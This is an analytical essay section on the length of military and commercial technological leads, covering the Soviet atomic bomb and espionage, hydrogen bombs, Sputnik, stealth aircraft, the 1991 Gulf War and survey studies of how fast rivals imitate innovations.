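Many of the forecasts were also vague. "Having the bomb" could mean understanding the design, running a reactor, testing a device or building up a stockpile, and few forecasters said which they meant. "Five years" was a popular forecast in 1945, 1947 and 1949. Gordin suggests that the apparent agreement reassured everyone, although the forecasters had reached the same number by different and sometimes contradictory arguments.

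Historians also disagree about why American intelligence did not do better. In Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable Nuclear Spies*, two reviewers of Houghton's book on the subject reject his view that a more centralised service would have produced better estimates, and instead blame the exclusion of outside scientists. The comparison of forecasts only weakly supports the reviewers, because nuclear physicists and engineers also produced the CIA's estimates.

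### What the spies supplied

Forecasters gave espionage hardly any weight. Groves knew more than anyone else about Soviet spying on his project but seems not to have considered it in his forecast. The CIA's analysts thought that a shortage of uranium would cancel out whatever the spies had learned.

The Soviet Union had good information very early. In October 1941 a British spy gave it a secret report concluding that a bomb was possible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. Soviet officials did nothing with the report for a year. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who came to lead the Soviet project, saw the report in late 1942 and realised that a bomb was much more feasible than he had thought. By early 1943 his scientists also knew about plutonium, which the public first heard of in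 1945.

The best-known spy, Klaus Fuchs, was a German-born physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Carnegie Corporation (1995) reports that he supplied a sketch of the bomb with its dimensions and the principle of implosion, in which ordinary explosives squeeze the nuclear material until it detonates. Other spies at Los Alamos confirmed parts of this information. Historians identified one of them, the engineer Oscar Seborer, only about 70 years later, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

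This information was useful because Soviet scientists could understand and check it. According to *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (Shamberg, 2001), the Soviet Union in the 1930s had a strong group of nuclear physicists and the first cyclotron (a particle accelerator) in Europe. In 1941 two Soviet physicists calculated for themselves that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235.

Spies could not supply uranium, factories or a government willing to pay for them. In May 1945, after years of excellent intelligence, Kurchatov and Beria asked for only about 400 more staff for the main laboratory. Stalin made the bomb a top priority after Hiroshima, because he learned more about its importance from the bombing than from any secret report. Soviet scientists also found 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, which Kurchatov said saved a year on the first reactor.

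Estimates of the time spying saved are fairly similar. Carnegie Corporation gives Holloway's view as months or even years, Burr says a year or two, and the estimate in an essay by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is about two years. A stolen design saves time only if the design would otherwise have been the last part ready, and in the Soviet case the main obstacle was uranium. This suggests that the bomb drawings alone saved less than two years. The reports on reactors and plutonium helped with the slower part of the work and may have mattered more.

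The first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was close to a copy of the American one, and in 1951 the Soviet Union tested a better design of its own. Soviet designers had put the copy first because they knew it would work, and they could probably have finished their own design sooner if they had needed it. The stolen American drawings therefore probably saved them less than the two years between the tests.

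### Having bombs and being able to use them

The official American figures, declassified decades later, show how few bombs the United States had for most of the monopoly.

| Year | American atomic bombs |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |
| 1950 | 299 |

None of the bombs of 1948 was ready to drop. The historian David Rosenberg found that a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one, and there were only a few trained teams. The batteries ran down within days, and the team had to open the bomb again to recharge them. Each bomb weighed about five tons and was so bulky that the crew had to lift it into the aircraft from a pit. Only about 30 bombers could carry it, all from one group in New Mexico, and they would have needed bases overseas to reach Moscow. In January 1949 the new head of Strategic Air Command, Curtis LeMay, ordered his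 crews to practice an attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew completed the mission as planned.

The stockpile was small partly by choice. The United States demobilised quickly after the war, and many of the scientists left Los Alamos. The Hanford reactors also began to swell from radiation damage in 1946, so their operators shut one down and ran the others at lower power. Production improved after tests in the spring of 1948 showed that designs using less plutonium worked. The number of bombs then more than tripled in a year, so the United States was only beginning to build a large force when its monopoly ended.

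The Soviet Union had the same difficulty. According to Burr, it had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. It first dropped an atomic bomb from an aircraft in October 1951, more than six years after Hiroshima, using a copy of American B-29 bombers that had made emergency landings on Soviet territory in 1944.

Brow holds that the United States lost its advantage when its monopoly ended in 1949, because each country could then destroy the other. This date is about a decade too early. The Soviet Union could hardly have reached most American cities in 1949, and by Brow's own figures, the United States had 3,127 strategic warheads in 1960 while the Soviet Union had 354.

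### What the monopoly was worth

In June 1948 the Soviet Union cut the roads, railways and canals to West Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone of Germany but was occupied by American, British and French troops. The American atomic monopoly had not deterred Stalin from starting the blockade. In July Truman sent about 60 B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Western powers supplied the city by air until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

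Soviet forces never shot at the transport planes, and fear of the bomb may have been one reason. But the Soviet Union had lost some 26 million people in the last war and had good reason to avoid another, whatever weapons its enemy had. Stalin also tightened his hold on Eastern Europe throughout the American monopoly on the bomb, and in February 1948 communists took power in Czechoslovakia.

The invasion of South Korea in June 1950 is better evidence that the American monopoly had restrained Stalin. He approved it within months of the first Soviet atomic test, and Burr argues that having the bomb emboldened him. But the timing has other explanations. The Chinese communists had just won their civil war, and American combat troops had left South Korea in 1949. Holloway argues that the American bomb probably made Stalin more careful about using force but also less willing to compromise, since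 he did not want to look intimidated. This fits the Berlin crisis well, because Stalin put pressure on the city and refused to back down for almost a year but avoided any step that would have started a war.

The monopoly had a clearer effect on the United States. Brow, drawing on the political scientist Michael Horowitz, says it gave American leaders the confidence to stay in Europe and let them offset the large Soviet army without keeping a comparable one. They could send soldiers home and return factories to civilian work.

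Some Americans wanted to use the bomb before the Soviet Union had one. Groves wrote in 1946 that a ruthlessly realistic country would destroy any unfriendly power's ability to make atomic weapons. The mathematician John von Neumann thought war was inevitable and favoured attacking at once. The government rejected preventive war for moral as well as military reasons. NSC 68, a secret policy review of April 1950, predicted that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant and doubted that it would force the Soviet Union to surrender.

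The military doubts had a solid basis. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon examined a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities with 133 atomic bombs, more than twice as many as the United States had owned the year before. The committee estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, but concluded that the Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe.

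The long forecasts also affected this debate. A government that expected to have the only atomic bombs until 1960 had little reason to hurry to build more or to attack. According to the foreword to Shamberg's study, containment, the American policy of resisting Soviet expansion, originally assumed that the Soviet Union was about a decade from a usable bomb. After the Soviet test, NSC 68 called for a huge increase in military spending. Truman hesitated over the cost until the Korean War began, and spending then roughly tripled.

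### Was a four-year lead decisive?

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was enough for a "decisive strategic advantage" and that a two-year lead probably was not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term means superiority sufficient for complete world domination. Christiano asked readers to correct him.

His reasoning begins with cost. He took conventional firebombing to cost about $10,000 for each person killed. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and if each of the two bombs dropped on Japan killed 100,000 people, then the cost per death was

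$2,000,000,000 / (2 × 100,000) = $10,000.

By this estimate, atomic bombs were no cheaper than conventional ones in 1945 for the same effect. Christiano estimated that they cost about a tenth as much as conventional bombs by 1950, when the United States had well over 100 of them and had already paid for the research. A leader therefore needed about four years after its first bomb to gain a large cost advantage over conventional weapons, and a rival two years behind would have had its own bombs by then. The estimate of deaths is at the high end, but a lower one would strengthen his point that the first bombs were expensive.

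One commenter on the post objects that the US arsenal still had fewer than 100 bombs in 1948 and that slow bombers would have had to get past new jet fighters. Another commenter answers that the arsenal was small because the United States had stopped trying to build more bombs. This commenter argues that a country that kept up its wartime production could have forced a surrender by dropping about a dozen well-maintained bombs on capitals and arms factories.

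The objection about numbers is stronger than the one about jets. Jet fighters made the B-29 obsolete, but they reached Soviet squadrons in quantity only around the end of the monopoly. The commenter who thought a dozen bombs would be enough is right that the United States could have built more, although trouble at Hanford would have limited the increase. But Harmon's committee expected 133 bombs to leave the Soviet army able to fight, and Germany had endured years of heavy bombing without surrendering. The forces the United States actually built did not give it a decisive advantage, though it probably could have gained one by 1949 or 1950 if it had prepared from the start and accepted a terrible war in Europe.

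### The hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its power from fusing light atoms, which requires the heat of an atomic explosion. In a two-stage bomb, radiation from an atomic bomb compresses a separate container of fusion fuel. Designers can make the explosion almost as large as they like by adding more fuel.

The United States tested a two-stage device on 1 November 1952. It exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its liquid hydrogen fuel had to stay extremely cold, and with its refrigeration equipment the device weighed about 80 tons. No aircraft could carry it.

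In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb with layers of fusion fuel and uranium around an atomic core. It was small enough for a bomber to carry, but most of its energy came from splitting uranium, and its designers could not make it much more powerful. It exploded with the force of about 400,000 tons of TNT, less than an ordinary atomic bomb the United States had tested nine months earlier. The Soviet Union tested its first two-stage bomb in November 1955, dropping it from a bomber.

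| What counts as a hydrogen bomb | United States | Soviet Union | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large bomb that uses fusion | November 1952 | August 1953 | 9 months |
| A two-stage bomb | November 1952 | November 1955 | 3 years |
| A two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | May 1956 | November 1955 | none (6 months behind) |

Three years is the best measure of the lead in design, because only the two-stage method could produce explosions of almost any size. The last row of the table overstates Soviet progress, because the United States tested a solid-fuelled bomb in March 1954 and had hydrogen bombs ready for its aircraft that year. The bomb tested in March was a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to Naval Gazing's *Nuclear Weapon Destructiveness*.

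Brow counts the 1953 test, calls the nine months an "imitation time" and links it to espionage. "Imitation" is misleading here. Fuchs had passed on early American ideas for a hydrogen bomb, but these did not work. The Americans found the two-stage method in 1951, a year after the British arrested Fuchs. The layered bomb was a Soviet design, largely the work of the physicist Andrei Sakharov.

When Truman was deciding in January 1950 whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, he asked his advisers if the Soviet Union could build one. They said yes, and he replied that in that case "we have no choice". The advisers had badly underestimated the Soviet atomic bomb program four months earlier and did not want to repeat the mistake. They were right that the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. Sakharov later wrote that Soviet leaders would have gone ahead whatever the Americans did, and would have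 seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness.

### Sputnik

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the 84-kilogram Sputnik, on 4 October 1957. In November it launched another, which weighed about 500 kilograms and carried a dog. The first American satellite, Explorer 1, weighed 14 kilograms and reached orbit on 31 January 1958, just under four months after Sputnik. The Soviet lead was therefore much more impressive in capability than in time.

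The United States could probably have launched a satellite first. In September 1956 an army rocket with a dummy final stage flew more than 3,000 miles and climbed to almost 700 miles. A working final stage might have put a small satellite into orbit, but the government had given the job to a navy programme that looked less military. The navy's rocket exploded on the launch pad in December 1957, and the army then put Explorer into orbit with a version of the rocket it had flown in 1956.

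The Soviet rocket was more powerful because its designers had built it as a missile to carry a very heavy hydrogen warhead. American warheads were becoming lighter, so American missiles could be smaller. The Soviet Union thus led in lifting power partly because it was behind in bomb design.

The same rocket had first flown as an intercontinental missile in August 1957. The American Atlas first flew its full range 15 months later, in November 1958. But both countries put their first few missiles into service around the end of 1959, so the Soviet lead in testing produced almost no lead in deployment.

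### The missile gap

After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States, a difference they called the missile gap. In 1958 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 such missiles by the early 1960s. In September 1961 it lowered its estimate of the launchers then in place to between 10 and 25, and the true figure was probably lower still. By the end of that year the United States had several dozen intercontinental missiles and about 80 shorter-range ones on submarines.

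American analysts had little direct evidence in the 1950s. Brow notes that new Soviet bombers surprised them in 1954, and that they admitted in an official estimate that year that they had no firm information on Soviet guided missiles. They therefore estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and tended to assume that the factories would build that many. But the first Soviet missile was expensive, took many hours to prepare for launch and needed an enormous launch site, so Soviet leaders built only a few and waited for a better one. Nikita Khrushchev, Stalin's successor, hid this by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

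U-2 spy planes had already shown that fears of a Soviet lead in bombers were exaggerated. They photographed too little of the Soviet Union to show whether it led in missiles, and Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. In August the United States recovered the first film from a spy satellite, and over the next year satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had few missile launch sites.

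John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap, but the administration still enlarged the American force, which grew to more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1967. In October 1961 the administration announced that the United States was well ahead. Many historians think this helped persuade Khrushchev to send shorter-range missiles to Cuba the next year, because he already had plenty of them and they could reach American cities from there.

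## Stealth aircraft and why some military leads last for decades

The F-117, an American attack aircraft that radar could hardly detect, entered service in October 1983. No other country had a stealth aircraft in service until China's J-20 fighter in 2017. By this measure the American lead lasted about 34 years, compared with four for the atomic bomb. The lead looks much shorter if it ended when rivals learned to keep stealth aircraft at a distance. For much of the 34 years, no other country was seriously trying to build a stealth aircraft.

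### How stealth works

Radio waves spread out on the way to an aircraft, and the echo spreads out again on the way back. The echo therefore weakens with the fourth power of the distance. If σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how large it appears to radar, the greatest distance at which a radar can detect it is

R = K × σ^(1/4),

where K depends on the radar.

A radar's detection range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, so halving the cross-section shortens the range by only about a sixth, as Brow points out. Most designers in the early 1970s therefore thought reducing it was a waste of effort. A reduction had to be enormous to be useful. If the cross-section falls by a factor of 1,000, a radar that could detect the aircraft at 200 miles detects it at about 36. At 600 mph, the warning time drops from 20 minutes to less than four. Each radar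 also covers about one thirty-second of its previous area, so planners can route the aircraft through the gaps between radars.

Lockheed's engineers achieved such reductions mainly through shape. A curved surface usually has some point that faces the radar and reflects waves straight back, much as a polished ball always shows a glint of the sun. A flat panel does this only when it faces the radar squarely. In 1974 the engineers began designing an aircraft made of flat panels, tilted so that most of the waves bounced away from the radar. They chose flat panels because their computer program could calculate the echo from them. Later programs could handle curves, which is why newer stealth aircraft look smoother.

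Special coatings absorb some of the remaining energy and turn it into heat. The surface must also be extremely smooth. Gilli and Gilli quote an account in which three screws that stuck out by less than an eighth of an inch ruined an aircraft's stealth.

The Lockheed design drew on a theory of how waves scatter from edges, which the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev had published and American intelligence translated in 1971. The Soviet Union had the theory first, but it put its money into air defence.

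### Dating the lead

At first the American work was not very secret, because nobody knew whether it would matter. After Lockheed won the prototype contract in April 1976, the government hid even the programme's existence. Alan Brown, one of the designers, later explained that secrecy also kept rivals from learning that someone had solved the problem. The prototype, Have Blue, first flew in December 1977. The United States did not reveal the F-117 until November 1988, five years after it entered service, and first used it in combat in Panama in December 1989. The 1991 war against Iraq showed the world what the aircraft could do.

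On 27 March 1999 a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 with a type of missile that the Soviet Union had introduced in 1961. The Serbs searched for it with a radar whose wavelength was about two metres. Stealth shaping works poorly against waves that long because they are close in size to parts of the aircraft, such as the tail. According to Brow, the F-117s had also been flying the same routes for days. He does not think this one loss ended the American advantage.

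Brow dates the end of what he calls the "universal advantage" to 2002. By then, he argues, China and Russia had begun to build layered defences to keep American forces away from their territory. Such defences combine long-range anti-aircraft missiles with weapons that threaten air bases and ships. They can stop a stealth aircraft without detecting it, for example by damaging its runway so that it cannot take off.

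| Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Have Blue first flies, 1977 | Russia's Su-57 prototype first flies, 2010 | 32 years |
| F-117 in service, 1983 | J-20 in service, 2017 | 34 years |
| F-117 in service, 1983 | Brow's date for access-denying defences, 2002 | 19 years |
| F-117 in service, 1983 | F-117 shot down over Serbia, 1999 | 15 years |
| War against Iraq, 1991 | Brow's date, 2002 | 11 years |
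| F-22 in service, 2005 | J-20 in service, 2017 | 12 years |
| F-22 in service, 2005 | Su-57 in service, 2020 | 15 years |

Brow's date of 2002 is the weakest in the table. He chose it because an American think-tank published its first papers on access-denying strategies that year, which shows when Americans began to worry rather than when the defences became effective. He also says that the United States had no operational stealth aircraft in the mid-1980s, though the F-117 was secretly in service by then. No war has yet tested China's or Russia's own defences against American stealth aircraft. The advantage has lasted much longer against weaker countries. In June 2025 American B-2 stealth bombers struck Iranian nuclear sites without loss, although Israel had already destroyed many of Iran's air defences.

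A determined rival needed less time than the 34 years the lead lasted. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and the countries that the United States bombed in the following decade could not build modern aircraft of any kind. According to Brow, China began work on a stealth fighter in the early 2000s and Russia in 2002. If he is right, each needed roughly 15 to 18 years, and the American lead had lasted almost two decades before either began.

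### Why plans and samples are no longer enough

Gilli and Gilli argue that an imitator gains an advantage only if it can acquire the necessary skills and factories fairly easily and if the leader's know-how reaches it before the weapon is obsolete. They think both conditions held around 1900 but neither holds now, because weapons have become so complex.

A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of pairs of parts that might interfere with each other grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, so a thousandfold increase in parts creates about a million times as many pairs. Most of those pairs never cause a problem, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown even faster, from about 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million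 in the F-35.

Early in the twentieth century, a country with good general industry could quickly start making a new kind of weapon. Rolls-Royce, then a car manufacturer, delivered excellent aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Today's weapons need specialised laboratories, machine tools and workers that civilian firms do not have. Shipyard workers, for example, need six to eight years to reach 90 percent of their peak productivity.

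Much of the necessary knowledge is also tacit, meaning that people learn it from experience and cannot fully write it down. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may know that one version of a part will be easier to make than another but be unable to say exactly why. Other knowledge belongs to an organisation, because hundreds of people each know a piece of it and have learned to work together. A spy can steal the final drawings but not the reasons for the thousands of choices behind them. Gilli and Gilli conclude that an imitator needs access to the people who did the work.

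They cite quiet submarine propellers. The Soviet Union learned from the spy John Walker how the United States made them, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. The rest of the story weakens their case, because it shows that a follower lacking a crucial skill can sometimes buy equipment that makes up for it. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union evaded export controls and bought suitable machines from the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine, with control systems from Kongsberg in Norway. Western officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived.

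Japan's F-2 fighter is stronger evidence for Gilli and Gilli's argument. Japan was rich, led the world in several high technologies and had worked with the United States on weapons for decades. It based the F-2 on the American F-16, but the result was no better than the F-16C and cost at least twice as much.

### The *Dreadnought* and the F-22

HMS *Dreadnought* joined the British fleet in December 1906 with ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines. Germany's first comparable ship, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, less than three years later. Germany did this even though its new ships were too wide for the Kiel Canal, which linked its two coasts, and enlarging the canal took years.

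The *Nassau* was not quite the *Dreadnought*'s equal. It had 11-inch guns and older piston engines, and Germany had no turbine-driven battleship in service until 1912. By that stricter standard, Germany took between five and six years to match the *Dreadnought*, about half the 12 years China took to answer the F-22.

China had advantages that Germany lacked, including cyber espionage and a global market in electronics and machinery. But it still lagged in stealth and engines in 2019, according to The Diplomat. The J-20 first flew with Russian engines, and most of the early aircraft entered service with them.

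The main weakness in the comparison is that Germany and China started from different positions. In 1906 Germany made more steel than Britain and had world-class gun makers. China in the early 1990s was poor and bought its best fighters from Russia. China's slow progress may reflect that starting point as much as the complexity of stealth.

Comparing the United States with the Soviet Union partly avoids this problem, because both had built fighters for decades. The Soviet MiG-15 first flew three months after the American Sabre. But the American F-15 entered service in 1976, and the Soviet fighters that could match it, the MiG-29 and the Su-27, followed in 1983 and 1985, a lag of seven to nine years. This supports Gilli and Gilli's argument, though the Soviet economy was also in worse shape by then.

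Robert Farley, in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth Seeking Military Technological Superiority* (2019), also objects that the *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, so other navies could copy it without inventing much. He considers precision-guided weapons a better comparison with the *Dreadnought* than stealth, and China has mastered those weapons more successfully than stealth. He adds that export controls and patents also slow imitators. Some of the delay that Gilli and Gilli attribute to complexity may therefore come from these legal barriers.

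China has made a lot of progress since this exchange. By 2025 it had well over 200 J-20s, more than the 187 F-22s the United States built for service. It had also revealed a second stealth fighter, the J-35, and in September 2025 it showed the naval version taking off from the aircraft carrier *Fujian*. Two large tailless aircraft, probably prototypes of a newer generation, appeared over Chinese cities in December 2024.

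Engines have improved more slowly. Newer J-20s use the Chinese WS-10, and photographs suggest that China has been flying the aircraft with the more powerful WS-15 since about 2023. China has published no figures on how reliable the WS-15 is or how many aircraft carry it, so outsiders cannot say whether it matches the F-22's engine, which has been in service for two decades. Outsiders also cannot say how well the J-20 avoids radar.

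The Chinese record fits a moderate version of Gilli and Gilli's argument. Complexity made imitation slow and expensive, and engines took longest because so much of the skill lies in manufacturing. But complexity did not protect the American lead indefinitely against a rich country that kept trying for more than twenty years.

### The war of 1991

Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition began six weeks of air attacks on 17 January 1991, then drove Iraq out in a ground war of about 100 hours. The war is the usual example of what a long technological lead can do, and Leopold Aschenbrenner later used it in an argument about AI.

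The F-117s made up 2.5 percent of the coalition's aircraft on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War but attacked 31 percent of the targets. Earlier air forces had to destroy a country's outer defences before they could safely attack its capital, but the F-117s bombed Baghdad from the first night, and Iraq never shot one down. However, American government auditors concluded in 1997 that between 41 and 60 percent of the F-117s' bombs had hit their targets, not the 80 percent the military had reported.

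The American VII Corps did most of the ground fighting against Iraq's best troops, the Republican Guard. The figures in the table come mostly from *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996).

| | Coalition | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Troops | 795,000 | Hundreds of thousands; the exact number is unknown |
| Killed | 240 | Unknown; estimates run from a few thousand to tens of thousands |
| Armoured vehicles lost in VII Corps's battles | At most 36 | Up to 1,350 tanks and 1,224 troop carriers |

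American Heritage puts American losses at 147 killed in action and 467 wounded. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's rate in its 1967 victory. Every published forecast of losses had been too high, the closest by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

### Biddle's explanation

Biddle, an American defence analyst, set out to explain why so few coalition soldiers died. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks and 2,100 other armoured vehicles survived the bombing. The conscripts at the border mostly surrendered, but the crews of at least 600 tanks in the better divisions fought back. This contradicts what many people assumed, that aircraft had destroyed the Iraqi army or its will to fight before the ground war began.

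Better tanks are not enough to explain the outcome either. The US Marines attacked in M60 tanks from the 1960s, which lacked the thermal sights and modern armour of the army's M1A1s, and lost fewer tanks than the army did. In exercises at the army's training centre in California, units with M1A1s usually lose to a very skilled opposing force that simulates Iraqi-type tanks, though that force has the advantage of training on the same ground all year.

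Biddle also doubts that poor Iraqi soldiering alone explains the result. The Arab armies in 1967 and the Italians in North Africa in 1941 fought about as badly but still inflicted losses at least ten times as high.

He argues that advanced technology multiplied the damage caused by Iraqi mistakes. Republican Guard crews piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The piles could not stop a modern shell, and they were the only features on a flat desert, so they showed American gunners where to aim. Iraqi observation posts failed to warn the main force of attacks. During weeks of bombing, crews had also learned to stay out of their tanks and run to shelters when they heard explosions. When the American ground attack began, many thought it was another air raid and left their tanks empty. Coalition aircraft thus helped the ground troops even where they had destroyed few vehicles.

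The coalition also needed skill to exploit these mistakes. In the battle of 73 Easting, an American armoured cavalry regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm on 26 February. Captain H. R. McMaster's company of nine M1 tanks and twelve lighter Bradley vehicles destroyed 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. About 85 percent of the regiment's shots hit. By the end of the battle the Iraqis had lost 113 armoured vehicles, while Iraqi fire had destroyed one Bradley and killed one American.

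### Refighting 73 Easting

Researchers had reconstructed the battle minute by minute and built a computer simulation of it. They could then change one condition at a time and rerun the simulation. The table gives the number of American vehicles lost out of about 70.

| Iraqi mistakes | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning | All | 2 |
| No warning | All | 5 |
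| Poor positions | All | about 2 |
| Neither | All | almost 50 |
| Poor positions | No thermal sights | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights | 16 |
| Poor positions, no warning | No thermal sights or control of the air | 40 |
| Poor positions, no warning | All, but in a straggling formation | more than 25 |

In the simulation, better Iraqi positions alone raised American losses from two vehicles to about five, and a timely warning alone didn't raise them. Correcting both mistakes raised them to almost 50, because either mistake was enough to give the Americans an opening. If the tanks were badly placed, the Americans could see them through the sandstorm with thermal sights and destroy them before the Iraqis could see anything, even if the Iraqis expected an attack. If the tanks were well dug in, the sights couldn't detect them, but the Americans could still catch crews who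 had no warning outside their vehicles. The Americans had to fight alert opponents at short range only when the Iraqis had corrected both mistakes.

The same tank was worth far more against a careless opponent than against a careful one, so a single number for quality, like the one in Lanchester's equations, can't represent its value. Biddle concludes that new technology widens the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but may change little between two skilled ones. He therefore warned the United States against cutting training to pay for new weapons.

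The simulation covers only one battle, on unusually open ground, and depends on its designers' assumptions about how weapons and soldiers perform. The run without mistakes also assumes that the Iraqis fought as well as American troops in every other respect. It shows what American technology might have achieved against a first-rate army, but digging better positions and posting better lookouts would not have made the Iraqi army first-rate.

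### The critics

In 1997 *International Security* published three replies to Biddle, which he answered in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle 1997). The political scientist Daryl Press argued that either better technology or better skill was enough to produce the result. At Burqan, in Kuwait, Marines with older weapons had beaten off an Iraqi counterattack without loss, which suggested that skill was enough. The evidence for technology came from Wadi al-Batin, where Iraqi tanks had hit M1s at close range without penetrating their armour.

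Biddle replied that Burqan was a poor test because the Marines were mostly defending, and armies have often repelled clumsy attacks without losses. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks shot terribly, scoring only four to eleven hits at point-blank range, but they still knocked out four M1s by hitting the thinner armour at the side or rear. A better army would have tried to get such shots more often.

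Biddle's answer on Wadi al-Batin is convincing, but he and Press were partly answering different questions. Press wanted to explain why the victory was lopsided, while Biddle wanted to explain why losses were ten times lower than in earlier lopsided victories. Israel's success in 1967 suggests that an army can win quickly without a large technological lead. The coalition might have won easily with either its technology or its skill alone, but still have needed both to lose only 240 people.

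Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts thought the coalition's better knowledge of what was happening on the battlefield explained more, and accused Biddle of relying almost entirely on one battle. He answered that the simulation of that battle took up about eight of his article's 40 pages. His answer is partly fair, since the surviving tanks, the Marines' losses and the comparisons with earlier wars are separate evidence. But the claim that a skilled defence would have inflicted such heavy losses on the attackers rests mainly on the simulation and the training exercises.

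Thomas Keaney, the third critic, put more weight on air power. By contrast, Press (2001), in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War*, called air power "neither sufficient nor necessary" for defeating Iraq and credited the training and equipment of the American and British ground troops. If he is right, stealth was not essential to the victory, although it made the first attacks on Baghdad much safer.

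Chinese officers studied the 1991 Gulf War closely. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), their main lesson was that the branches of the armed forces had to fight together, and they paid too little attention to the coalition's better training. The war also persuaded them that air power was useful for more than defence. The American lead thus brought an easy victory but also gave the United States' most capable future rival a reason to start catching up.

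## What studies of many technologies find about the length of leads

In most American industries in the 1980s, research managers thought that a rival could copy a major new product within three years. The Wright brothers' lead over the Europeans lasted about that long. Studies of many products show what is typical better than a few famous races do, but most cover commercial goods, and they do not all measure the same kind of lead.

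### How soon rivals find out and copy

The economist Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms on how fast information about their work reached competitors. Rivals generally knew about a firm's development decisions within 12 to 18 months. The details of how a new product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

A rival that knows about a product still has to develop its own version. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes an earlier survey of 48 new products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, in which he and his colleagues found that the imitator needed on average 70 percent of the innovator's time and 65 percent of its money. They measured time for both firms from the start of applied research to the day the product went on sale. For 34 of the products, the figures came from actual imitations. The other 14 had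 no imitator yet, so the innovating firms supplied estimates.

Mansfield's ratios varied widely. For about half of the products, the imitator took either less than 40 percent of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator. About one product in seven cost at least as much to imitate as to invent, often because making related products had taught the innovator things that its patents did not reveal. The Soviet Union likewise took about as long as the United States to get from its first reactor to its first atomic bomb, even with excellent spies.

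These ratios are not lead times, because a lead also depends on when the follower starts. Suppose that the innovator needs T years, that the follower starts s years after the innovator does, and that it needs r × T years. Then

lead = s + r × T − T.

If T is five years and r is 0.7, the follower needs three and a half years. If it waits until the product is on sale, in year five, that is also the length of the lead. But if it hears about the project after 18 months and starts at once, the lead is 1.5 + 3.5 − 5 = 0, and both products go on sale at the same time. An early leak about what a rival is working on can therefore save more time than a later leak about how the product works. Many firms would still wait, since nobody knows that early whether the product will work or sell. Competitors had imitated only 60 percent of the successful patented products in Mansfield's sample within four years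 of introduction.

The firms thought patents had delayed imitators by less than a few months for about half of the products, but by four years or more for about 15 percent. Patents mattered most for drugs, which are often cheap to copy once a chemist knows the composition. Jovanovic and Wang (2025), in *Idea Diffusion and Property Rights*, argue that innovators without effective patents rely on lead time to recover their costs.

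For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick and colleagues asked 650 research managers in 130 lines of business how long it would take to duplicate a competitor's innovation well enough to have a significant effect on the market. The table shows how many industries had a median answer in each range.

| New product | Up to 1 year | 1 to 3 years | 3 to 5 years | Over 5 years | Not possible in time |
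|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major, patented | 8 | 64 | 40 | 8 | 9 |
| Major, unpatented | 25 | 89 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Typical, patented | 44 | 72 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Typical, unpatented | 85 | 39 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

These are the opinions of well-informed people about what usually happens in their industry, and nobody measured how long actual copies took. The survey also left out firms without publicly traded shares, which include many start-ups. But its results on the cost of imitation agreed with Mansfield's.

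In a few industries, including guided missiles, copying was very expensive even when patents were weak. Levin and colleagues presume that the products were too complex to take apart and reproduce cheaply, as Gilli and Gilli later argued about modern weapons in general. The managers also rated ways of learning about a rival's new product on a scale from one to seven. Independent research scored highest, at 5.0, followed by taking the product apart (4.8), hiring the rival's researchers (4.1) and talking with its employees (3.6). A follower with a good laboratory should therefore catch up sooner. Mansfield likewise found that firms and countries that spend heavily on research adopt other people's inventions quickly.

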